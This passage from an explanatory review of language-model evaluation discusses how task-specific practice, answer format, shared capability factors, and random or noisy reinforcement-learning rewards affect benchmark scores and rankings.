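A second experiment changed the test instead of the models. ARC Challenge contains school science questions, and HellaSwag tests common sense. Evaluators normally score both by checking which possible answer the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question (cloze evaluation). Scored this way, newer and older models with equal compute were within about a point of each other. When the researchers rewrote the questions in the style of MMLU, with lettered options, the newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC Challenge and 11.4 on HellaSwag.

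Conversely, the newer models' lead on MMLU almost disappeared with cloze evaluation. They seem to have been better at picking a letter, and there is little sign that they knew more about the subjects. Leakage can't easily explain why their lead depended on the format, because a model that had memorised the ARC questions should have had an advantage in both formats.

The pattern holds on other benchmarks, though less clearly. The table gives the size of the gap between newer and older models in percentage points. The gaps left after fine-tuning are small, and either group can be ahead.

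| Benchmark | Direct evaluation | After the same fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge, lettered options | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, lettered options | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning tasks) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MMLU Pro (ten options per question) | 3.6 | 2.4 |
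| MATH Level 5 (hard mathematics) | 1.6 | 1.3 |

On MMLU Pro and MATH Level 5, the remaining gaps are statistically significant. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning data was a poor match for these two benchmarks. Its multiple-choice questions mostly had four options, so the models had little practice at answering with the letters E to J, which MMLU Pro also uses. When they cut MMLU Pro to four options, the gap after fine-tuning fell to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. This supports their explanation for MMLU Pro, but they have no similar test for MATH Level 5, where newer models may be better at hard mathematics.

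### What the causal claim assumes

Nobody outside the developers knows how much practice each model had, so the claim that practice explains the newer models' lead depends on assumptions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues assume that a model's date affects its accuracy through compute, practice on the test task, and possibly other improvements. They also assume that the shared fine-tuning brought every model to the same level of practice. Under these assumptions, practice accounts for 7.1 points of the newer models' lead on MMLU and 16.8 on GSM8K, while other improvements account for −0.4 and 0.0.

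One assumption is that fine-tuning after pretraining works much like mixing similar data into pretraining. To check this, the researchers trained a classifier to tell older models from newer ones by compute and accuracy. On GSM8K, it was right 74% of the time, but only 53% once the older models had been fine-tuned, close to the 50% expected from guessing. By these two measures, at least, the fine-tuned older models looked much like the newer ones.

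Another assumption is that practice stops helping after a certain point. Otherwise the newer models would still have an advantage from their extra practice after the shared fine-tuning. In that case, though, they should have kept some of their lead on MMLU and GSM8K, and they didn't.

A more worrying possibility is that the fine-tuning suited older models better. Several newer models, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, got worse under the standard settings, so the researchers had to use a lower learning rate for them. To test whether this affected the results, they chose the best learning rate for each newer model and kept the older models' settings the same. The gap on MMLU moved from half a point in favour of the older models to half a point in favour of the newer ones, so the choice of settings made little difference.

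Heavy fine-tuning may also remove differences of every kind, including real ones. When the researchers divided the same models by language, those trained on both Chinese and English led by 9.2 points on MMLU, and fine-tuning erased that lead too. But it did not erase the effect of compute. After fine-tuning, compute and date together explained 99% of the variation in MMLU scores, up from 94% before, and date contributed almost nothing.

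The estimated effect of other improvements on GSM8K scores is zero, but the standard error is 3.2 points, so the data are compatible with a true effect of about 6 points in either direction. The study covers base models from 2021 to 2024, and 36 instruction-trained and chat models showed similar results. Today's largest reasoning models may differ, and outsiders can't repeat the experiment on most of them because they don't have the weights.

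The newer models are still the better choice for someone who wants multiple-choice questions answered without training the model further. But their advantage doesn't show that their developers found a way to get more general ability out of the same compute.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Some abilities appear to be emergent, meaning that small models show no sign of them and larger models suddenly do. On MMLU, the older models in the study did no better than guessing until training compute reached about 1.3 × 10²² operations, roughly the level of the model Pythia 6.9B. After fine-tuning on 64,000 multiple-choice questions, with no change to pretraining, scores began to improve at 5.6 × 10²⁰ operations, around the level of Pythia 410M and about 23 times less compute.

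After fine-tuning, MMLU accuracy also rose steadily with compute, whereas the rise had looked sudden before. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variation in scores before fine-tuning and 95% after. The original threshold was therefore largely the point at which a model could handle multiple-choice questions with lettered options without practice.

Schaeffer and others had explained emergence differently, arguing that all-or-nothing scoring hides gradual progress. They recommended measures such as the Brier score, which accounts for the probability the model gives each answer. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used the Brier score on MMLU, the sudden rise remained. Cloze evaluation made the rise smoother even with all-or-nothing scoring, which again suggests that the sudden rise comes from the lettered format.

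The evidence from GSM8K is weaker. Fine-tuning on 320,000 worked problems lowered the threshold there by a factor of about 17, but that much training probably taught the models some mathematics. The lower threshold therefore doesn't show that the smaller models could do the mathematics beforehand.

### Common tasks and common answers

A model can be better prepared for one question than another even if nobody leaked the test or trained for it. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted this from how language models learn. Because pretraining teaches a model to predict likely text, the model should do better on tasks that are common in the training text and on questions whose correct answers are likely strings of words. Neither factor should affect a model that simply follows a procedure.

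Shift ciphers are a good way to test how much a score depends on resemblance to training. To encode a message, you move each letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet. A shift of 13 turns "cat" into "png", and a shift of 2 turns it into "ecv". Both are equally simple, but a shift of 13 is a well-known internet convention, and a shift of 2 is rare. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were much better at decoding messages with a shift of 13. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy also depended on the answer. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely sequence of words.

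These comparisons rely on guesses about what is common in training data. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) controlled directly how often tasks appeared. The researchers used tasks unlikely to occur in ordinary text, such as modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. They mixed examples into the pretraining data at set rates and trained models of several sizes. Models developed stronger internal features for a task when it appeared more often, and larger models also developed stronger features. A low score on a rare task can therefore mean that the model is small, that it was trained on few examples, or both.

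The effect is smaller in reasoning models but still present. McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). Its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

The frequency of the task mattered less. When asked to form acronyms, o1-preview got 100% right using the first letter of each word and 99.9% using the second letter, which is a much rarer request. But it wrote far more reasoning for the rare version. McCoy and colleagues suspected that the tasks were too easy to reveal a difference in accuracy, so they made some harder. When they asked the model to sort lists in which every word began with the letter i, it did substantially better at sorting them alphabetically than in reverse. So a model can score nearly the same on two tasks and still be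 closer to failing at one of them.

### Unfamiliar rules and languages

Counterfactual tasks also separate a skill from familiarity, by keeping the structure of a problem but changing a rule that training text nearly always follows. For example, 27 + 35 is 62 in base 10 but 63 in base 9, where you carry at nine instead of ten. Someone who understands carrying can adjust, even if slowly, while someone who has memorised sums will answer 62.

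*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) applied this idea to two small models trained with reinforcement learning. When the questions came with rules that contradicted familiar facts, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the 3-billion-parameter model. The researchers read the models' reasoning and concluded that the models were reciting what they had memorised instead of applying the new rule. That may be right, but such questions could also be harder for anyone, since you have to keep ignoring what you know.

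More recent reasoning models have a related weakness. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) compares everyday reasoning with formal logic. If a parent promises a child five dollars for mowing the lawn, most people infer that the child won't be paid if the lawn isn't mown, but that inference is a fallacy in formal logic. Reasoning models were almost perfect on patterns where everyday reasoning and formal logic agree, and much worse at matching everyday reasoning where they differ. These results are weaker evidence of a missing ability than the failures on ciphers, because a model that gives the formally correct answer may be following the standard its training rewarded.

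The largest drop is in programming. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the same 80 problems in ordinary and deliberately strange programming languages. One of the strange languages, Brainfuck, has only eight commands, and another, Shakespeare, makes every program look like the script of a play. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. In the strange languages, the best result was 11.2%, even though the models had the full documentation and, in some versions of the test, could see error messages and try again. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised scores by less than a point on average.

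Scarce training data probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because these languages are also hard by design, as Sharma and Chopra acknowledge. Data is certainly scarce: GitHub has about 685,000 projects labelled as Python, 2,028 labelled as Brainfuck and 11 labelled as Shakespeare. But Sharma and Chopra's results suggest that the design matters a great deal. The models did best in Befunge-98, which has only 86 projects. They scored at most 6.2% in Brainfuck, which should have been the easiest of the five if scarcity were the main cause, and solved nothing in Whitespace, which has 125 projects.

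Models don't always fail in these languages. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) describes how coding agents, which are models that can run programs as they work, handle the same benchmark. Metaprogramming means writing programs that produce other programs. An agent could, for instance, write Python code that generates the Brainfuck code it needs. This does solve the problem, and a human programmer might do the same, but it depends on how well training prepared the agent to use Python.

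### Scores and rankings that survive a change of test

If leakage explained most of a high score, models would do badly on new questions of the same kind. Sharma and Chopra cite a study by Zhang and others that compared models' scores on GSM8K and GSM1k, a similar test free of contamination. Some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k. A drop of that size matters when comparing models with similar scores, but it leaves most of a high score intact. GPT-6 Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 are also evidence that strong models do more than repeat what they have seen.

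But new questions don't remove the effect of training on similar ones. GSM1k tests the same kind of school mathematics as GSM8K, so a model trained on thousands of word problems will be well prepared for both. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues make the same point about MuSR and GPQA, which were added to a public leaderboard partly because they seemed free of leakage. Newer models had an advantage on both, but it vanished once every model had been trained on multiple-choice questions.

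Rankings are fairly robust as well. In the experiment with counterfactual rules, both models lost almost half of their accuracy, but the larger one stayed ahead. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ranked their 56 models on MMLU before and after the shared fine-tuning, and the models moved an average of 4.8 places. A random shuffle would have moved them nearly 19 places on average. One model moved 16 places, and model families whose scores had differed widely, such as Pythia and Qwen 1.5, performed about equally well for the same compute after the fine-tuning. An evaluator can therefore trust a large difference in rank more than a small one, but should still be cautious when two developers are known to have trained their models in very different ways.

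## Does one capability factor remain when every model gets the same preparation?

When researchers gave 56 models the same preparation for MMLU, the ranking stayed mostly the same. If the differences that remain after such preparation were the same on every test, capability would be a quantity that evaluators could measure with almost any sound benchmark. The evidence for this comes from statistical studies that look for a common factor behind many scores, and above all from an experiment in which researchers trained 61 models for each test before giving it.

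### From a table of scores to a few factors

If models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the rest, a few numbers can describe each model, instead of a separate score for every benchmark. Psychologists found this pattern in human test scores and called the common factor *g*, for general intelligence. Krakauer (2026) notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the term describes correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities. A strong common factor among language models therefore wouldn't show that any of them can do everything.

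The usual way to look for such a factor is principal component analysis. It finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, which is the first component. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Researchers report what share of the total variance each component explains. For 24 benchmarks on a common scale, with the same correlation r between every pair, the first component's share is:

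share = (1 + 23r) / 24

The share is 4% when the benchmarks are unrelated (r = 0), 70% when their correlation is 0.69, and 86% when it is 0.85. It measures how strongly the benchmark scores correlate but doesn't show why. The cause could be any difference between the models, including size and training data.

Studies that test models without first giving them the same preparation disagree about the number of capability factors. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two studies from 2023. Burnell and others found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić found one.

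### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Real tables of scores have many gaps, because developers stop using benchmarks that have become too easy and seldom go back to test old models on new ones. The Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, can work around the gaps. It is the formula for capability from the first section with the slope fixed at 1:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

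A computer estimates the abilities θ and the difficulties b together. It starts with guesses, compares the predicted results with the real ones, and adjusts all the values until the fit stops improving. The predictions depend only on the difference θ − b, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves them unchanged, and someone has to choose the zero point.

Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy benchmark. Its ability then equals that benchmark's difficulty, which we can set to 0. Model B scores 88% on the same benchmark, so its ability is 2. It scores 50% on a harder benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is also 2. Model A never took the harder benchmark, but the formula predicts that it would score 12%.

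*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of linking to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, although it had scores for less than a fifth of the possible combinations. It used whole-benchmark scores and gave each benchmark its own slope. The research organisation Epoch AI based its Epoch Capabilities Index on this method, and by mid-2026 the index combined 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI fixes the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

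A single number per model accounts for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Ho and colleagues also compared this number with time horizons. The evaluation group METR uses these to measure how long a task an AI system can complete at a set success rate, based on the time the task takes people. They fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. The single number explained 85% of the variation in time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), compared with 62% for the typical individual benchmark.

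Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories and 0.79 within a category. But its *Benchmark scores are well correlated* cautions that correlations look higher when the data are sparse and cover many years, as with time horizons, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

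The units are also hard to interpret. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) points out that Epoch AI doesn't tie the index to any outside quantity, such as hours of work, which makes benchmarks easy to add but the result less interpretable. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the spacing of the scale depends on modelling assumptions. A rise from 130 to 140 may not be the same improvement as one from 140 to 150.

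### What the single number leaves out

Several Claude models scored higher than their overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the programming test, and lower on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyses 39 benchmarks and finds one dominant dimension, plus a second component it calls "Claudiness". Ho and colleagues describe this second component as strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. They take the prediction errors as weak evidence that developers optimise for different things. If developers do, the second component partly reflects training choices.

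*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* observes that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, so no single ranking of benchmarks by difficulty fits both.

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analyzed answers to individual questions from more than 4,000 open models on six benchmarks. They compared six possible structures and preferred one with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. A single factor could not account for the pattern of answers. Scores on the general factor rose very reliably with model size, but scores on most of the benchmark-specific factors did not. Some of these varied with later training. Models with instruction training scored much higher on the factor specific to following instructions and lower on the one specific to the reasoning test MuSR.

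Ranking the models by the general factor gave nearly the same overall order as the public leaderboard, with a correlation of 0.86, but only one of the models in the leaderboard's top 1% stayed in the top 1%. Many of the entries are fine-tuned or merged copies of a few base models, so the sample provides less independent evidence than its size suggests.

### Training every model for the test

None of these studies equalised preparation. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) gave every model the same task-specific fine-tuning before each test. They called the resulting performance "model potential".

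The researchers used 61 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Pythia, GPT-2 and Yi families. The 24 benchmarks covered language understanding, common sense, question answering, science, mathematics and medicine. They fine-tuned each model on each benchmark, making five passes through at most 50,000 examples. For each pair, they tried three learning rates and kept the version that did best on separate validation questions, leaving 1,464 fine-tuned models. To save memory, they trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole network.

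The researchers measured how well two benchmarks agreed about the order of the models with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

The 61 models form 1,830 pairs. In direct evaluation, the average τ between two benchmarks was 0.52, which means they ranked about 76% of the model pairs in the same order. After fine-tuning, the average τ was 0.76, which corresponds to about 88% of the model pairs, so the typical number of disagreements fell by half, from about 440 to 220. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

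| Measure | Direct evaluation | After the same fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement between benchmarks (τ) | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Natural Questions against the other benchmarks (τ) | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| The two mathematics benchmarks (τ) | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Variance explained by the first component, all models | 70% | 86% |
| Variance explained by the first component, Qwen only | 74% | 93% |

After models got extra practice on each benchmark, benchmarks in different subjects came to agree almost as well as benchmarks in the same subject. If the benchmarks had disagreed mainly because they test different skills, the disagreements should have remained. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the additional factors in direct evaluation may reflect differences in how much task-specific training the models had received.

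Two further checks support this reading. Putting five solved examples in the prompt, a much weaker kind of preparation, raised average agreement only to 0.61. Random error in the scores doesn't explain the improvement, because agreement still rose from 0.58 to 0.77 when the researchers treated statistically insignificant differences between models as ties.

The choice of benchmarks may have slightly improved the final figure. Zhang and colleagues dropped five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models failed to improve with fine-tuning, and a sixth, Paws-EN, because its ranking of models under direct evaluation conflicted with nearly all the others. Dropping Paws-EN made direct evaluation look more consistent, though, so that exclusion probably didn't exaggerate the benefit of fine-tuning.

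### Did fine-tuning create the common order?

The fine-tuning itself could have produced the agreement, since all 24 fine-tuned scores might just measure how much a model gains from a short course of training. To test this, Zhang and colleagues needed a measure that was taken before fine-tuning and not based on the benchmarks.

The test measured perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts a text. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely continuations. The models only had to predict ordinary writing, without answering questions or following an answer format. The texts were Wikipedia articles, questions from the StackExchange forums and abstracts of scientific papers, all from 2025. Every model predated 2025, so none could have memorised them.

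The ranking of base models by perplexity before fine-tuning agreed with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning at an average τ of 0.78, about as well as the fine-tuned benchmark rankings agreed with one another. If fine-tuning had created this shared order, there would be no reason for it to match how well the models predicted unrelated text before fine-tuning. The order must have been largely present in the pretrained weights.

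The same comparison gave only 0.51 for instruction-tuned models. Zhang and colleagues expected this, because instruction training tends to improve benchmark scores while making a model worse at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity is therefore a useful shortcut only for evaluators who have access to the base model.

The perplexity result answers the sceptic's objection, but another explanation is possible. Larger models with more training generally predict text better and also do better on benchmarks. Perplexity and model potential might correlate only because both depend on how much computing power was used in pretraining.

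### How much of the factor is size?

The first component does rise with pretraining compute, as Zhang and colleagues show, and their largest models have about 200 times as many parameters as the smallest. Almost any reasonable test would separate models that far apart. When the researchers compared only models of similar size, the benchmarks agreed much less:

| Parameters | Agreement in direct evaluation (τ) | Agreement after the same fine-tuning (τ) |
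|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 billion | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 billion | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 billion | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 billion | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 billion | 0.15 | 0.43 |

Fine-tuning helped in every group. But among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, τ was 0.28, which means that two benchmarks rank only 64% of model pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance.

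Results for individual families show the same thing. The eight Pythia models all read the same amount of text and differ mainly in size, and agreement among them rose from 0.25 to 0.88. The Yi models all used similar amounts of compute, and agreement rose only from 0.25 to 0.30.

Zhang and colleagues regard the weaker agreement as expected, since removing differences in size removes the main difference between the models. That is fair, and a single factor could still exist within each group. Models of similar size may differ so little in it that random error and incomplete fine-tuning hide their order. But the same numbers would appear if models of similar size had several separate strengths. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, and this matters when comparing close rivals. For two leading developers' newest models, the within-group figures are probably a better guide than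 the overall 0.76.

### Beyond multiple choice

Most of the 24 benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, and only two, GSM8K and Natural Questions, required a model to write its own answer. An agent that repairs software or plans an experiment has to use tools, recover from mistakes and keep track of its progress over many steps. A few thousand labelled examples may not equalise preparation for such work. The link between Ho and colleagues' scale and METR's time horizons suggests that a general factor extends to longer tasks, but the models in that comparison had not received the same preparation and came from different years.

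Train-before-test is also hard to apply to the models that safety evaluators worry about most. Many newer benchmarks come without training data, and some commercial developers make it hard for outsiders to fine-tune their models. Zhang and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers publish training sets, and they present model potential as an addition to direct evaluation rather than a replacement.

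A reliable ranking would not answer every safety question either. Suppose ten models rank in the same order on a chemistry exam and on a dangerous laboratory task. Evaluators could then use the exam to identify the most dangerous model, but not to determine whether that model can complete the task. They would also need to know how exam scores correspond to laboratory performance. Kendall's τ doesn't provide this information, because it doesn't account for how far apart the models are.

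### Does the factor depend on which models are included?

Voudouris and colleagues object to the way most researchers apply the Rasch model to AI. An item counts as difficult because many systems failed it, and a system counts as able because it solved items that others failed. This reasoning is circular without an independent account of what makes an item hard. Two items with the same estimated difficulty may require completely different skills. The estimates also shift when researchers add strong models or remove weak ones, even though a system's capability can't depend on which other systems they test.

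The objection matters in practice mainly when models have different strengths and the table is missing some scores. If models differed in only one respect, adding more of them would refine the estimates and might move the zero point, but it wouldn't systematically change any model's rank.

Suppose a model, V, has a score only on a vision benchmark, where it gets 50%. Its estimated ability therefore equals that benchmark's difficulty. A coding benchmark has its difficulty set to 0, and both benchmarks have a slope of 1. If the other models in the pool are coding specialists that score 73% on coding and 27% on vision, their estimated ability is 1 and the vision benchmark's difficulty is 2. V's estimated ability is then also 2, so it ranks above them. If the other models are instead vision specialists that score 50% on coding and 73% on vision, their estimated ability is 0 and the vision benchmark's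 difficulty is −1. V's estimated ability is then −1, so it ranks below them, although its answers are the same.

This is an extreme case, and Ho and colleagues reduced the risk by leaving out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. But even with complete data, the strength of the factor depends partly on which models are included. When Zhang and colleagues used the same 24 benchmarks and the same fine-tuning, the first component explained 93% of the variance among Qwen models and 67% among Yi models. A single model's fine-tuned score on a benchmark stays the same whatever else the researchers test.

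Voudouris and colleagues accept the Rasch model when a theory predicts how difficult each item will be. Psychologists who study working memory, for example, can predict that people will find a list harder to recall if the distractors are the same items in a different order. They can then use the model to refine a prediction they made before collecting the scores.

### Fixed scales of difficulty

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, try to supply such difficulties for language models. They wrote 18 rubrics for rating a question's demands from 0 to 5 or more, each covering one kind of ability, knowledge or other requirement. In one well-known puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the reader has to say where Sally will look for it. This puzzle might rate 4 for understanding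 other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and its ratings agreed well with people's.

To profile a model, the evaluator plots its success against the level of demand on each scale and estimates an ability from each curve. The profile doesn't depend on any other model's answers, and it can help explain failures. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model should fail because its second ability is too low. For 15 language models, these ratings predicted success on individual questions better than the other methods Zhou and colleagues tried, especially on new tasks and benchmarks.

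The profiles also give a reason to doubt that one number is enough to describe a model's capability. Knowledge scores depended mostly on model size. Models that write out long chains of reasoning scored higher on reasoning and, more surprisingly, on understanding other minds. A developer can therefore improve some abilities much more than others by choosing a different kind of training.

Fixed scales do not equalise preparation, however. One of the 18 rubrics rates how unusual a question is, but it gives the same rating for every model, whatever each one saw in training. Train-before-test addresses that problem but provides no independent measure of difficulty. Evaluators could combine the two by giving models of similar size the same fine-tuning and then profiling them on the 18 scales. If the abilities still rose and fell together from model to model, that would be much better evidence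 for a single capability factor that is more than model size.

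## How do rewards and training objectives change the performance a model shows?

Two developers could train the same model on the same mathematics problems and get different scores, because the training signal affects which of its possible answers the model gives. A model that finds the right answer in half its attempts will look much stronger if training makes it do so every time, even if it has learned no new mathematics. In some experiments, scores rose sharply after training with rewards that contained no information about mathematics.

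### Predicting text and answering well

Real text contains many mistakes, so a model trained to predict it will sometimes predict a mistake. Suppose a web page contains a badly spelled homework question followed by two wrong answers. A third answer on that page is probably wrong too, so a model that predicts text well should write a wrong answer, even if it could solve the problem in another context.

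Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Say careful writers get a certain kind of question right 95% of the time and careless writers 40%. If c is the probability, judging by the prompt, that the writer is careful, the best prediction is a weighted average:

P(right answer) = 0.95 × c + 0.40 × (1 − c)

With a tidy prompt, c might be 0.9, and the model would answer correctly 89.5% of the time. With a sloppy prompt, c might be 0.2, and the same weights would produce correct answers only 51% of the time. Pretraining would penalise the model for doing better than that. If writers get the answer right 51% of the time but the model gave it a probability of 99%, the model's average penalty would rise from about 1.0 to 3.3 bits. Real models are more complicated, but OpenAI researchers saw this kind of effect in Codex, an early programming model, which wrote worse code when the prompt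 contained deliberate bugs.

Instruction training uses examples in which even a clumsy request gets a good answer. In the formula, this pushes c towards 1 for anything that looks like a request. The training also gets the model used to a chat template, the standard markers that separate a user's message from the reply. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that base models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, which had not had this training, became much worse at mathematics when the official chat template was added. An evaluator who uses the same chat template for a base model and its instruction-trained version will therefore exaggerate how much instruction training improved the model's mathematics.

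Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that even meaningless placeholder text in the prompt substantially raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics. Their companion post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports a 19.4% improvement over the default prompt. The weights were the same in both tests, so the lower score underestimated what the model could already do.

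### How reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer, for example by comparing it with an answer key. The most popular version is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each training question, the model writes a group of answers, and the checker gives each one a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

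advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose two of eight answers are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the advantage is +1.73 for each right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make every word in the right answers more likely and every word in the wrong answers less likely. The model then writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

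GRPO keeps training stable by limiting how much each update can change the model, which is called clipping. With a typical limit of 20%, once a word's probability has risen from 50% to 60%, the algorithm stops pushing it higher until the model has written new answers. Many versions also penalise the model for becoming too different from the original.

If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The algorithm can only reinforce answers the model already produces at least occasionally.

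Checkers make mistakes too. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, use a simple measure of how much information the rewards contain:

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers rewarded) − (share of right answers rejected)

A perfect checker has J = 1. If the checker gives the opposite reward 40% of the time, J is 0.2, and in theory the model should still learn, but more slowly. In one study in the review, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, when researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the training questions. With correct rewards, it reached 75.85%. The same base model started at 41.6% in Shao and colleagues' experiments, probably because the two studies prompted or graded it differently. Much of the rise from 4.82% may therefore not reflect improved mathematical ability.

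Tossing a coin to decide each reward gives J = 0, and the same theory predicts that the model should learn nothing.

### Random rewards that raised scores

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several flawed rewards, including one decided by coin toss, and kept everything else about the training the same. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

| Reward | Which answers earned it | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
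|---|---|---|
| Correct | Those that matched the answer key | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those that matched the model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | Those that matched a common wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | About half, chosen by chance | 21.4 |
| Format | Any with an answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain from rewards for correct answers. Rewarding 70%, 30% or even 0.1% of answers at random raised performance by 15 to 20 points, while rewarding none left the model unchanged. Rewards for wrong answers may have helped because many of those answers came from mostly sound reasoning.

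Llama and OLMo2 models gained little from random or incorrect rewards, and some got worse. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gains also shrank on new questions. On the 2024 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, random rewards raised its score by 10.2 points and correct rewards by 15.3. On the 2025 edition, written after the cutoff for the model's training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

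Rewards assigned by coin toss can't teach a model mathematics, so the rise from 49.4% to 70.8% doesn't show that the model learned a lot of it. Either the first score didn't reflect something the model could already do, or the second overstates its ability.

### Amplified habits

Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the answers written only in words. During training with random rewards, the share of answers containing code rose as high as 95.6%.

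If the accuracy of each style had stayed the same, this change would have raised the overall score to about 59.5%, accounting for roughly half the gain from random rewards. Averaging over the different rewards, Shao and colleagues found that 58.3% of the improvement came from questions on which the model switched from words to code.

Making the model begin its answer with a promise to use Python raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% with no training. The same opening lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%, so using Python helps only a model that is good at it. Rewarding correctly formatted answers no longer helped when the reward was limited to answers without Python. But rewarding incorrect answers still improved performance on MATH-500 under the same restriction, so other habits, such as repeating itself less, must matter too.

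Random rewards can strengthen a habit, and Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping. Random rewards push each word's probability up as often as down, so without clipping the pushes should cancel out. With clipping, once a probability has risen above an upper limit, the algorithm ignores further upward pushes but still applies downward ones. Below a lower limit, it does the opposite. Wu and colleagues give an example in which the limits are 20% above and below the starting probability. A word that starts at 50% has limits of 40% and 60%, so the two effects roughly balance. A word that starts at 85% has an upper limit of 102%, which it can never reach, so only the lower limit has any effect, and that effect is to raise the probability. Words that are already likely, and the habits they belong to, therefore tend to become more likely.

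When Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three different ways, random rewards no longer gave a reliable improvement, although some runs improved by chance.

If this explanation is right, the 49.4% score underestimated what the existing weights could do, since adding one sentence to the prompt raised the score by 15 points. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat prompting with a few worked examples, which requires no training, before anyone credits it with improving reasoning.

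### Memorised answers

Wu and colleagues think Qwen's training data included problems from the MATH-500 test. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Qwen also answered 53.6% of these unfinished problems correctly. On LiveMathBench, a set released after the Qwen model, it didn't reproduce the rest of any problem and answered 2% correctly.

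They also built a test of randomly generated arithmetic problems with up to 20 steps, which no model could have memorised. After training on 700 of these problems with correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily on new ones. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly ruined its performance.

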